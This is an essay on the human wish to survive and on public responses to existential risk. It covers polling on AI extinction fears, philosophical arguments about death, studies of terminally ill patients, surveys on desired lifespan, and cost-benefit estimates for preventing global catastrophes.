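# The human desire for survival and public responses to existential risk

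## Whose survival people care about, and why the public response is a puzzle

The desire for survival is the wish to go on living. Most people also care about the survival of their children, parents and friends, and more loosely about that of humanity as a whole. Philosophers debate why continued existence is worth wanting, and psychologists study how the thought of death affects people. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so it threatens everyone whose survival people care about. Large minorities of Americans tell pollsters that artificial intelligence (AI) may end the human race, yet very few treat AI as a leading political issue.

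For *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), the US magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters across the country between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Overall, 25% of respondents thought extinction from AI was likely but did not put AI among their top two issues.

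Of every 27 voters who expected extinction, 25 (about nine in ten) ranked at least two other matters above AI. Only about 2% of the sample, around 60 people, both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. Most of the 6% who ranked AI that highly therefore did not think extinction likely, and must have had some other reason for their choice. The published figures imply that about 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Because of rounding, the 7% could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%, but even at 11%, only a small minority of those who expected extinction ranked AI highly.

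### Whether these voters care

The Argument's headline has it that these voters "don't care". That is a stronger claim than the numbers support.

A survey that asks people to choose their two top issues measures rank, so it can miss an issue that matters a good deal to someone but comes third. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) instead asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote in the congressional elections. 44% called AI very important, though it ranked only eleventh. Respondents could call as many issues very important as they liked, and the 16 percentages add up to 823, so the average voter chose about eight. A voter with eight such issues would have to leave out six if asked to choose only two.

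The format does not explain everything, though. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1,012 likely voters chose the country's biggest and second biggest issues from a list of 16. If they had spread their choices evenly, each issue would have drawn about 12% of voters, but AI drew 4%. Pew's 44% also cannot be read as the share who worry about extinction, since a voter may care about AI because of jobs, schools or the electricity bill. In the same survey, 61% disliked political leaders who support building data centres nearby, an objection that has little to do with extinction.

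The Argument's published summary gives no date by which extinction was supposed to be likely. The 27% may therefore include both people who think AI will probably cause human extinction in the next few centuries and people who expect it within ten years. The first group can sensibly vote based on this year's prices, but it is much harder to understand why the second group would.

A voter may also expect extinction but think nothing can be done about it. People who name an issue as a political priority usually think politicians could do something about it, or at least that one party would handle it better than the other. Someone who believes companies will build AI whatever Congress does has little reason to rank it as a top political issue, however much the prospect frightens her. She lacks what psychologists call efficacy, the belief that something can be done about a threat and that one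 can help do it.

The magazine's own analysts offered a different explanation, which is hard to reconcile with their headline. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they see no effect of AI in their own lives. In their polling, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but supported one in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Jain compared this with the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that had protected abortion nationally. He said that overturning it was unpopular in advance, but polls gave little idea of how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported a similar pattern, in which AI data centres were a major factor for over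 half of midterm voters, although that finding concerns buildings in people's own communities, not extinction. This evidence is suggestive at best, because one analogy and two industries cannot establish that visible harm changes opinion, and Jain himself thought it too soon for anyone to claim to know the political implications.

It is also uncertain how much thought respondents gave their answers. According to The Argument's *How our surveys work*, the magazine keeps its questionnaires to six minutes or less for the median respondent, so that people with little interest in politics do not drop out. It discards answers from people who rush, checks that respondents are registered voters and weights the sample to match the registered electorate. These measures are good reasons to trust that 27% of such voters would give this answer, but weaker reasons to think that each of them holds a settled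 belief about the end of the world, the kind one would expect to show up in the rest of their politics.

None of this resolves the puzzle. If even a modest share of the 27% mean that humanity will probably end within their own lifetimes, and think that governments could prevent it, those people's ranking of issues is very strange. The published figures don't show how many such people there are.

### Oneself, one's family, humanity

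It also matters whose survival a respondent has in mind, since people can want themselves, the people they love, or humanity to survive.

People usually want themselves, their loved ones and humanity to survive, so it is easy to miss that these are different desires. A man who stocks a bunker for one wants to survive a catastrophe and may not much care who else does. A mother who runs back into a burning house for her son wants him to live more than she wants to live herself. A dying engineer with no children or close family who leaves her savings to a programme that tracks asteroids can expect no benefit for herself or anyone she loves. She presumably leaves the money because she wants there to be people after she dies.

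Extinction in the near future would take all of these away together, so we can't tell from an answer about near extinction which of them the respondent minds losing. Asking about later dates helps to separate them. Extinction in 2036 would kill most of the people now answering surveys, along with their children. By 2200 everyone alive today will be dead anyway, and a respondent's personal stake will have shrunk to descendants she will never meet. By the year 3000 she will have hardly any stake except a concern for humanity as such. An undated question therefore leaves unclear both how urgent the danger is and whose deaths the respondent has in mind. Two people may both call extinction likely while one is thinking of her own death and the other of strangers a thousand years away.

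A disaster can also kill people and everyone they love without ending humanity, as a war that wiped out one small country would.

### What counts as an existential risk, and what would be bad about extinction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he classified risks by how many people they affect, from one person to a local group to the whole world, and by whether those people could recover. He called a risk "endurable" if they could recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it would annihilate them or cripple them permanently. For one person, a terminal outcome might be death, permanent severe brain injury, or a lifetime in prison. An existential risk is one that would be terminal for humanity as a whole.

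Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. This definition is wider than human extinction because it includes disasters that billions of people might live through, such as a collapse from which civilisation could never recover or a permanent worldwide tyranny. It is also narrower, because on a literal reading it need not include human extinction if other intelligent beings from Earth went on to a splendid future. Most studies of public opinion avoid these complications and ask only about human extinction.

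Human extinction could be bad in two different ways. It could involve many deaths, up to eight billion if it happened suddenly today, along with pain, terror and unfinished lives. It would also mean that there would be no later generations, and nobody to continue today's sciences, languages, religions and families.

Mass death and human extinction can each happen without the other. If every couple on Earth stopped having children and the last people lived out their full span in comfort, humanity would go extinct without anyone dying early. If a plague killed half of humanity and the survivors rebuilt, four billion people would have died, but there would still be people in a thousand years. Anyone who fears for her own life, or for her daughter's, has a reason to prevent the plague. But the length of their two lives gives her no reason to mind an end to births. To regret that, she must care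 about what happens after they die, or need the prospect of a human future for something in her own life. When people tell a researcher that extinction would be terrible, they may be thinking only of the deaths, so psychologists have run experiments to separate concern about the deaths from concern about extinction itself.

### Bad, likely, worrying, urgent

A similar confusion affects the words pollsters use to describe public opinion. Saying that people "fear" extinction or "take it seriously" can mean that they think it would be bad, that they think it is likely, that they feel concerned about it when asked, or that they rank it above other public problems. The gap in The Argument's poll is between how likely people think extinction is and how high they rank it as an issue. The poll did not measure how bad they think extinction would be or how concerned they feel about it.

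People can worry about an outcome without thinking it likely. YouGov surveyed 2,177 US adult citizens between 18 February and 1 March 2026 and found that 41% were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race, compared with the 27% in The Argument's poll who thought extinction from AI likely. The comparison is loose because YouGov asked about "a technology" without naming AI, and sampled adult citizens where The Argument sampled registered voters. Still, the pattern is not irrational. A person told that her plane has a one in fifty chance of crashing would not think a crash likely, but she would be foolish to board. Responses also depend on how likelihood questions are worded. Politico's pollsters found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could wipe out human society, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End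 Humanity*.

People's concern also doesn't match how bad an outcome would be. In YouGov's survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on personal privacy, twice the share who were concerned about the end of the human race. Hardly anyone can believe that misinformation is worse than human extinction, but people encounter misinformation every day and have no doubt that it exists.

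Deciding whether a risk should be a priority means comparing it with other problems. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reports the reasons given by members of the public who disagreed. The most common theme was that other priorities mattered more. Many objected to the comparison in particular, and one thought it "a little extreme" to put AI beside nuclear war. People who object in this way may think extinction from AI is unlikely, or just that other dangers come first, and could still think extinction would be a serious matter.

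In the textbook theory of rational choice, how much a risk matters depends on how bad the outcome would be, multiplied by its probability. How much priority it deserves depends on how far action would reduce that product, and how much the action would cost. Suppose the chance of sudden extinction this century is 1%. With eight billion people alive, and counting only deaths, the expected toll is 80 million. A policy that cut the chance to 0.9% would save eight million lives in expectation, which would justify a great deal of expense. But a policy that left the chance unchanged would save nobody, so a voter can consistently think extinction terrible, likely and frightening, yet give it no priority, if she believes that no available policy would change the odds. This calculation does not settle whether the absence of later generations should count as a further loss. If it should, the stakes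 could be far larger.

### Four positions

Some argue that wanting to stay alive and keep their families alive gives people enough reason to pay to prevent extinction in the near future, since it would kill everyone now living. Others hold that humanity's survival matters in its own right, and that people who think clearly about it would want humanity to continue even after they and everyone they love have died. Still others disagree, arguing that extinction need not be a great loss, especially if it came without suffering, because people who never exist cannot miss the lives they did not have.

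The remaining position is that death frightens people so they avoid thinking about it, and a plain warning can therefore push the danger it describes out of their minds. This is a claim about psychology, and it is compatible with any of the three views about value. If it is right, some of the voters who expect extinction but rank other things above it may be among the people most frightened by it.

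## Why people want to go on living

Anyone who argues that people should pay to prevent extinction because it would kill them assumes that death is bad for the person who dies. Nearly everyone assumes this, but philosophers have disputed it since antiquity. They have also disagreed about whether the wish to live needs a reason.

### Self-preservation as a starting point

Baruch Spinoza thought the desire to go on living needed no reason. In the sixth proposition of Part III of his *Ethics* (1677), he wrote that "Each thing, insofar as it is in itself, strives to persevere in its being". This applies to stones and trees as well as people. In the seventh proposition, he identified this striving with the thing's essence. On this view, trying to stay alive is part of what a person is, and doesn't depend on first judging that life is worth continuing.

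Spinoza's proof rests on two earlier propositions, that only an outside cause can destroy a thing and that nothing contains anything that would destroy it. According to the philosopher Valtteri Viljanen, most commentators have concentrated on these propositions. The proof seems to have a gap, because a thing could contain nothing self-destructive and still make no effort to survive, as appears to be true of a pebble. Suicide is also a problem for Spinoza, because he had to attribute it to outside causes overpowering the person, which is a strained description of someone who has thought the matter over calmly.

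Thomas Hobbes had used the same drive more narrowly a generation earlier. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that without government nobody would farm, because nobody could count on keeping the crop, and there would be no trade, building or learning. Worst of all, people would live in "continual fear, and danger of violent death".

In chapter 14, Hobbes argued that each person in that condition has a right to use his own power to preserve his life, and that it is against reason for him to do anything that would destroy it. Because a war of everyone against everyone threatens every life, each person should seek peace. He must give up some of his freedom, provided that others do the same, since a man who lays down his weapons alone only makes himself easier to kill. They must also all accept a ruler strong enough to punish anyone who breaks the agreement. None of them needs to care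 whether anyone else survives. The danger Hobbes had in mind was also close and constant.

### Epicurus's argument and Nagel's reply

Hobbes took it for granted that people are right to fear death. Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, thought the fear was a mistake. The argument of Epicurus, in *Letter to Menoeceus*, goes roughly as follows:

1. Everything good or bad for a person lies in sensation.
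2. Sensation ends with death.
3. So being dead is neither good nor bad for the person who has died.
4. If something causes no distress when it is present, it is groundless to be distressed by the prospect of it.
5. So it is groundless to be distressed by the prospect of being dead.

In the letter, which the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius preserved in his *Vitae philosophorum*, he also argued that "when we are, death is not come, and, when death is come ...". By this argument, death is bad for no one, because the living have not died and the dead do not exist. The argument applies only to being dead. Dying may still hurt, and the dead person's family will still grieve.

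The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, added a comparison with the time before birth. Nobody is upset about the ages that passed before they were born, although they did not exist then either. Lucretius thought the time after death was the same, so it should not upset them either.

The best-known modern reply is *Death* (Nagel, 1970), in which the American philosopher Thomas Nagel rejected the first premise. He argued that a man whose friends betray him has suffered a misfortune even if he never finds out. People are unhappy to discover a betrayal because it was already bad before they knew about it. Nagel also imagined an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. The man doesn't mind his condition, yet people pity him because they compare it with the life he would otherwise have had.

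Nagel also thought death was bad because of the life it takes from someone. He argued that since we know who suffered this loss, we don't need to say when it happened.

Suppose a car kills a woman of 20 who would otherwise have lived to 85, and a stroke kills a man of 80 who would otherwise have lived to 88. She loses 65 years and he loses eight. If all those years would have been about equally good, her death is about eight times as bad for her as his is for him. Most people would agree that her death is much worse, but it is hard to see how Epicurus could agree, since neither of them feels anything after death.

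The calculation gives strange results in other cases. If the woman already had an incurable disease that would have killed her at 21, the car took only one year from her, and her death comes out as much less bad than the old man's. Few people would accept that. One could say that the disease and the car together took 65 years from her, and that she was unlucky to have two causes of an early death instead of one. But this means deciding which possible futures count when working out what someone has lost.

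Nagel leaned towards mourning a man who dies at 80 for the 120 years he missed by not living to 200, though this may seem odd when nobody has ever lived that long. He argued that a person's life seems, from the inside, to have no natural limit, and that if people normally lived for a thousand years, everyone would call death at 80 a tragedy. He concluded that death at 80 may be a tragedy even now, but one that happens to more people.

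Thomas Nagel replied to Lucretius that a person who dies could have lived longer, but could not have been born much earlier, because anyone born a century earlier would have been somebody else. She therefore lost no years of life by not being born sooner.

In a footnote, Nagel admitted that this troubled him. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which people grow from spores that could have hatched thousands of years sooner. Someone who hatched late might regret missing thousands of years of life, but would hardly feel about it as people feel about dying. So the loss of years cannot be all that troubles people about death, and Nagel suspected that the rest had to do with their different attitudes toward the past and the future. A patient would usually rather have had a painful operation yesterday than face one tomorrow, even if yesterday's was worse. Deprivation explains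 why it is worse to die at 20 than at 80, but not why the prospect of nothingness frightens people of any age.

Nagel thought it could be sad for Beethoven or for the world that Beethoven had no children, but that it could not be a misfortune for the children he never had. Extinction would deprive people who are alive when it happens, but Nagel's reply gives no reason to think it would deprive anyone who never came to exist.

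### Reasons to stay alive

Nagel thought that what people lose when they die is experience itself, which he considered so valuable that life could be worth living even when bad experiences outweighed good ones. He did not think the same of mere biological survival, and supposed that almost everyone would be indifferent to whether they died immediately or fell into a coma immediately and died twenty years later without waking.

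The English philosopher Bernard Williams looked for reasons to live in each person's own desires. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), he distinguished desires that people have only on condition of being alive from desires that give them a reason to be alive. A man with toothache who expects to live wants a dentist, but dying would also end the toothache, so this desire gives him no reason to live. A woman who wants to see her son grow up has a reason to stay alive, because her desire doesn't depend on assuming that she will be. Williams called desires like hers categorical, and held that death is bad for people partly because it prevents them from satisfying such desires.

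It follows that a comfortable person with no categorical desires would have little reason to go on, and that people's reasons for living can run out. Williams took his title from a play by Karel Čapek in which Elina Makropulos has taken an elixir and has been 42 for 300 years. Everything bores her, and she eventually refuses another dose and dies.

Williams argued that an endless life would become tedious for anyone. If a person's character stays the same, everything that could matter to someone with that character will eventually have happened to them many times. If their character keeps changing, new things can interest them, but their present desires give them little reason to look forward to their later life, because whoever is living it will want quite different things.

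The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied that some pleasures stay pleasant however often they are repeated, if they are spaced out. People who have eaten thousands of good meals still enjoy the next one, and the same seems true of music and sex. This looks right, but it may not fully answer Williams, because few people stay alive for good meals, and a pleasure can make an endless life bearable without giving anyone a reason to want it. Williams's worry about changes of character seems weaker. Most people change a great deal between 20 and 80, yet a woman of 20 still has reason to want to reach 80.

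How soon boredom would set in must depend on the person, and for some people it might never set in. Nothing in Williams's argument counts against wanting another thirty years. His idea that people live for particular things is more useful here. Many of those things involve other people, and some would lose their point if nobody survived to carry them on. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea of a collective afterlife starts from this observation.

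### What natural selection favours

Evolutionary biologists can explain why people want to live without settling whether they are right to want it. Natural selection works on inherited differences between individuals. If some people are more wary of cliff edges than others, partly for genetic reasons, the wary ones tend to live longer and have more children. Over many generations their caution becomes normal. This does not require any idea of death. Fear of heights, pain from a burn and panic at not being able to breathe are enough, and each is a reaction to something close at hand.

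Selection also favours protecting relatives, who carry many of the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the condition in 1964. A gene for helping relatives spreads when

*rB > C*

Here *C* is how many offspring the helper gives up, *B* is how many more the relative has as a result, and *r* is how closely the two are related. The value of *r* is one half for a child or a full sister and one eighth for a first cousin. A gene that led a woman to give up two future children to save her sister would therefore spread if the sister went on to have more than four as a result. For a cousin, the number would have to exceed 16. For strangers, *r* is close to zero and no number would be enough, although people may still help strangers in the hope of getting help in return.

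If a few people inherited a trait that made them work to prevent a disaster that would kill everyone, they would leave no more descendants than people without the trait, and probably fewer. If they failed, everyone would die, and if they succeeded, the survivors would include people who had done nothing to help and had raised more children instead. Selection could in principle favour species whose members had such a trait, but species appear and disappear much more slowly than individuals, so most biologists expect selection among individuals to outweigh this effect.

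The theory therefore predicts that people strongly fear near dangers and fiercely protect children, but have no comparable drive to preserve the species. This could explain why some voters expect extinction from AI yet rank other issues higher, though several other explanations also fit. The prediction also covers only inherited drives. People could still learn to care about preserving the species, just as many learn algebra without an inborn drive to do it.

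### The will to live among dying patients

The philosophers' accounts and the evolutionary one both suggest that the wish to live is strong. In *Will to live in the terminally ill*, Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999) studied how steady it is by asking cancer patients in palliative care in Winnipeg to rate their will to live twice a day on a 100-millimetre line. Of the 585 patients admitted between November 1993 and May 1995, 168 were well enough to take part and agreed to.

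The typical change in a patient's rating was under 10 millimetres, whether the two ratings were 12 hours or 30 days apart. But each patient's largest change averaged 33 millimetres over 12 hours and 68 over 30 days. A patient who marks a line twice a day for three weeks gives dozens of ratings, so a single terrible night can produce a large maximum. Only patients who stayed at least 30 days could contribute to the 30-day figure. Even so, a third of the scale is a large change in someone's wish to be alive over 12 hours, and it is a good reason for doctors not to act at once on a request to die.

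Relias Media's *Will to Live in the Terminally Ill* reports that depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and general well-being were the best predictors of terminally ill patients' will to live. Over time, physical symptoms replaced psychological ones as the most important predictors. Patients who are struggling to breathe may have little attention left for other concerns.

Chochinov and Tataryn later grouped the patients by how their ratings changed during their stay, Psychiatric News reported. Of the 164 patients in the published groups, 95 (58%) kept a strong will to live throughout and 19 kept a moderate one. Another 29 lost much of their will to live, 16 gained some, and five had a weak will to live throughout. Those five were the least likely to live with a partner, though five people are far too few to support any general claim about partners. Their anxiety was more than three times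 that of the patients whose will stayed strong. The sample left out patients who were too ill or confused to answer, so it may overstate the will to live on the ward.

A larger study gives better evidence that other people matter to the will to live. Chochinov and his colleagues studied 189 patients with end-stage cancer and found that hopelessness, a lost sense of dignity and feeling like a burden to others were each linked to the will to live, according to The Hospitalist's *Sense of Dignity Drives Will to Live Among Terminally Ill Patients*. The study doesn't show which comes first. A patient may stop wanting to live because she thinks she is a burden on her daughter, or she may start to see herself as a burden after she stops wanting to live.

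### How long people want to live

Healthy people also put limits on their wish to go on living. For *Living to 120 and Beyond*, Pew Research Center asked 2,012 US adults in 2013 whether they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120. While 56% said no, 68% thought most other people would say yes. The median desired lifespan was 90 years, about 11 years more than life expectancy at the time, and 9% wanted to live past 100.

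Twelve years later the answers had barely changed. In Pew Research Center's *On average, Americans want to live until they’re 91* (2025), which surveyed 8,750 adults, 29% wanted to reach at least 100. Pew's detailed results put the median at 90 again and show that 11% wanted to live past 100. So about 18% must have named exactly 100, and by the same arithmetic about 9% named exactly 80. The more than a quarter of people who picked one of these two round numbers seem unlikely to have thought hard about how much life they want, and may just be naming what sounds like a good long life.

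How long people want to live also depends largely on whether they expect to be healthy. A 2025 review, *Bridging expectations and science*, describes a survey by Donner and colleagues in which 79.7% of respondents wanted to live past 120 if they were sure of staying physically and mentally well, and 53.1% wanted to live indefinitely. Without that assurance, 65.3% preferred to live only to 85. *Comment les Européens se voient vieillir* (2026), a report from the French care company Clariane, found that three quarters of Europeans wanted to live as long as possible, but 88% agreed that a long life makes sense only in good health.

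Even with good health guaranteed, not everyone wants a much longer life. In May 2026 the French pollster Odoxa asked 1,005 adults whether they would want to live past 150 in good health if it were possible. Bénin Web TV's *Sondage : vivre jusqu'à 150 ans ?* (2026) reports that 56% said no. The same share had turned down Pew's treatments. Only 33% of those aged 65 and over said yes, compared with 54% of those aged 35 to 49.

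In the same poll, 71% thought such long lives would be bad for humanity. Opponents worried most about overpopulation and the cost of pensions and care. The reported answers don't include boredom, Williams's reason, but the pollster may not have offered it as an option. Someone could want a very long life and still refuse it because of what would happen if everyone had one. One of the poll's sponsors was publishing a book on extreme longevity, which is some reason for caution about how the questions were framed.

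### What they want the years for

The sacrifices people would make for a longer life give some evidence of why they want one. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 US adults that *National Geographic* commissioned. A third said they would give up alcohol for good in exchange for a safe treatment that added ten healthy years, but only 15% would give up their favourite food and 9% would leave their relationship. Nearly a fifth would give up nothing.

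The 9% may be low partly because some respondents have no partner to leave. Refusing an imaginary treatment also has no consequences, and someone who tells a pollster that they wouldn't give up cheese for ten more years may change their mind when a doctor offers them the same choice. But 64% also said they would accept a shorter life to avoid physical and mental decline, so clearly many of them do not put length of life above everything else.

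Buder and Biró (2026), in *Longevity*, asked 5,000 people aged 18 to 74 in Germany, the United States, France, Sweden and Japan what they would do with extra healthy years. Respondents mostly mentioned leisure, travel, family and friends. Only 9% of Germans and 13% of Americans were interested in working longer. Respondents in Japan wanted to live for fewer years than their life expectancy at birth.

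In 1983 the psychologist Marsha Linehan and her colleagues published a questionnaire on why people would not kill themselves if the thought occurred to them. The reasons fall into six groups: beliefs that one can cope and that life is worth living, responsibility to family, worries about one's children, fear of suicide itself, fear of what others would think, and moral objections. Several of these reasons could keep someone alive who no longer enjoyed anything, and some, like wanting to see a child grow up, are what Williams meant by categorical desires.

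Most people strongly want to live, though illness can weaken that desire within hours. Much of the desire consists of wanting to be with certain people and to do certain things. A person offered the chance to survive a catastrophe that killed everyone she knew would live longer, but without most of what she wanted those years for, and it isn't obvious that she should accept.

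## Is the wish to stay alive reason enough to prevent catastrophe?

A person who cares only about herself and the people she knows has an obvious interest in avoiding a catastrophe that would kill them all. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimated how much reducing the risk of such a catastrophe is worth to Americans. They concluded that the government should spend far more on prevention even if future generations do not matter.

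### What a small cut in the risk is worth

Shulman and Thornley defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They used the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from an engineered pandemic, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one occurring is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. At a constant rate, that is about 1.85% per decade. Five billion deaths would be at least five ninths of the world's population, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

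They recommend precautions such as better protective equipment, safer laboratories, prototype vaccines and a network to monitor waste water for new pathogens. They also want missiles taken off hair-trigger alert and more research on AI safety. They estimate that the full set of measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

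Economists compare lives with dollars by using the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people will each pay $1,000 to cut their own risk of dying this year by one in 10,000, together they will pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life for this group is $10 million. Governments estimate the figure by asking people what they would pay to reduce a risk, or by looking at what they do, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

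Suppose a disaster would kill all 340 million people in the United States, and a policy cuts the chance of it by 0.1 percentage points. The policy saves 340,000 lives in expectation. At an illustrative $10 million per statistical life, that is worth $3.4 trillion, or $10,000 per person.

Shulman and Thornley got a much lower figure because they made cautious assumptions at almost every step. They counted the deaths of only five ninths of Americans, valued each life at $7 million, the bottom of the department's range, and discounted the benefit at 7% a year as if all of it came at the end of the decade. On those assumptions, the cut is worth $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life it saves would go to Americans already alive, so it is worth about $517 billion to them alone, still more than the package costs. They thought a cut of 0.5 points was more realistic. With that cut, the department's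 main figure for the value of a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion about AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He pointed out that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5% of GDP a year. In most of the scenarios he modelled, it made sense to spend at least 1% of GDP a year (roughly $300 billion in the United States), even for people who place no value on future generations' welfare. Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million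 a year, though they relied on an estimate for 2020.

The right amount to spend on safety depends heavily on how much of the risk the spending can remove. Klement reports in *Preventing the Terminator scenario* that Jones's results include 5.9% of GDP a year if safety work can remove a fifth of the risk instead of half, and 29.5% if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not give the exact number.

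### Where critics attack the calculation

No catastrophe on this scale has ever happened, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting past cases. Shulman and Thornley admit that the estimates for AI are the most speculative, and that small changes in the wording of a question have had an implausibly large effect on machine learning researchers' answers. But an error in the total risk wouldn't change the value of reducing it by a given amount. If Ord's figure for AI were 1% instead of 10%, the risk per decade would fall from 1.85% to about 0.9%, and a cut of 0.1 percentage points would be worth just as much. It would be harder to achieve, since the package would have to remove about a ninth of the risk instead of an eighteenth.

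A bigger weakness is the claim that the package would achieve this cut. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine an enormous number of worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and suggesting that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. This is plausible, but it nearly restates the claim. On their most cautious assumptions, the package only breaks even for people now alive if it cuts the risk by about 0.08 percentage points, so a modest overestimate of the cut would mean that it costs them more than it is worth.

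The case for the pandemic precautions is firmer. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect these precautions to cost. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so this argument does not depend on forecasting anything unprecedented.

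Other critics object to valuing large risks by scaling up from small ones. A worker who will take an extra $1,000 a year for a one in 10,000 risk of death would not agree to certain death for $10 million. She also may not have $100,000 to pay to avoid a one in 100 risk. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), which considers whether a court should halt a particle accelerator that might destroy the Earth, accepts that what people will pay is not proportional to the risk. The American judge Richard Posner had therefore used a lower value of life for very small risks. *The Black Hole Case* rejects this adjustment, because a life is not worth less when the chance of losing it is smaller, and applies a standard $5 million to everyone on Earth. The total for the 6.8 billion people alive in 2009 is $34 quadrillion, so even a one in a million chance of destroying the world would have an expected cost of $34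 billion.

This objection weakens Jones's figure more than Shulman and Thornley's. Their package would cut each American's risk by about 0.055 percentage points over ten years, or roughly one in 18,000 a year, which is similar to the risks covered by studies of wages and safety equipment. Jones's $100,000 figure applies the same rate to a risk of one in 100. His comparison with Covid-19 avoids the problem because it starts from what a country actually gave up, although people also stayed home to protect hospitals and obey the law.

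*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) rejects cost-benefit analysis when the possible outcome is total ruin. It argues that harm that lasts forever is infinite, so any chance of it above zero outweighs every finite benefit. But a government often faces some chance of ruin whatever it does, and comparing one infinite harm with another doesn't help it choose. The loss is also finite for someone who cares only about her own life, since she would have died within a few decades anyway, so it can be infinite only for people who value a future they will not see.

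### Why a shared interest produces little effort

One might expect people to demand these precautions if they are worth so much to those now alive. The $400 billion package would cost about $1,200 per American over ten years. It would cut each person's risk of death by 0.055 percentage points, which is worth $5,500 at $10 million per statistical life, more than four times the cost.

But suppose that one woman sends in her $1,200 and nobody else does, and that her money buys a proportionate share of the reduction. Her risk falls by less than two in a trillion, which is worth less than a hundredth of a cent to her. Even if she loves ten other people as much as herself, the reduction in risk for all of them is worth less than a cent to her. This is a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain if everyone contributed, but each person does better by keeping her money whatever the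 others do.

Voting has the same problem. If she has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election in which the whole package is at stake, her vote cuts her own risk by about one in 18 billion, which is worth a twentieth of a cent to her. It also has a one in ten million chance of saving about 180,000 American lives, which at the same price is worth about $180,000 in expectation. She therefore has a strong reason to vote for the package if she cares about strangers, but almost none if she cares only about herself. Shulman and Thornley note that few people have a self-interested reason to work for a safer world, even though many would benefit from one. Politicians have little incentive to take up the cause either.

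Hobbes's solution to this kind of problem was a ruler who could make everyone comply at once. The modern equivalent is a tax. A selfish person can sensibly support a tax that takes $1,200 from everyone, even though she would never donate $1,200 herself. Countries have no such ruler, so they have to make agreements. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a precaution that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries that shared the cost would gain from it.

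Voters give up nothing by telling a pollster that AI is a top issue, so the collective-action problem cannot directly explain why so few do, though it may explain it indirectly. Someone whose vote will almost certainly change nothing has little reason to spend time learning which policies would reduce the risk, so she may never come to believe that the government could do anything about it.

### When the wish to live favours taking a risk

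Nuclear war has no benefit to offset the risk of dying in it. Advanced AI might kill everyone, but it might also cure diseases and slow ageing, so someone who badly wants to live has a reason to care about both possibilities.

Suppose a man has 15 years left and can take a gamble that will either kill him at once or give him 150 years. If he cares only about his expected number of years, he should accept as long as

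*(1 − p) × 150 > 15*

where *p* is the chance that it kills him. He breaks even at a 90% risk of death. A woman with 60 years left breaks even at 60%.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applied this reasoning to everyone now alive. He compared building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Without it, he assumed, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

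The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the assumed 1,400 years of life. Suppose that a superintelligence which doesn't kill anyone has only a 10% chance of delivering them, and otherwise leaves people with their 40 years. The break-even risk then falls to 77%, or to 25% if the chance is only 1%. Bostrom calls his assumption conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infectious disease, but this already assumes that it can stop ageing.

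### Diminishing value and the option of waiting

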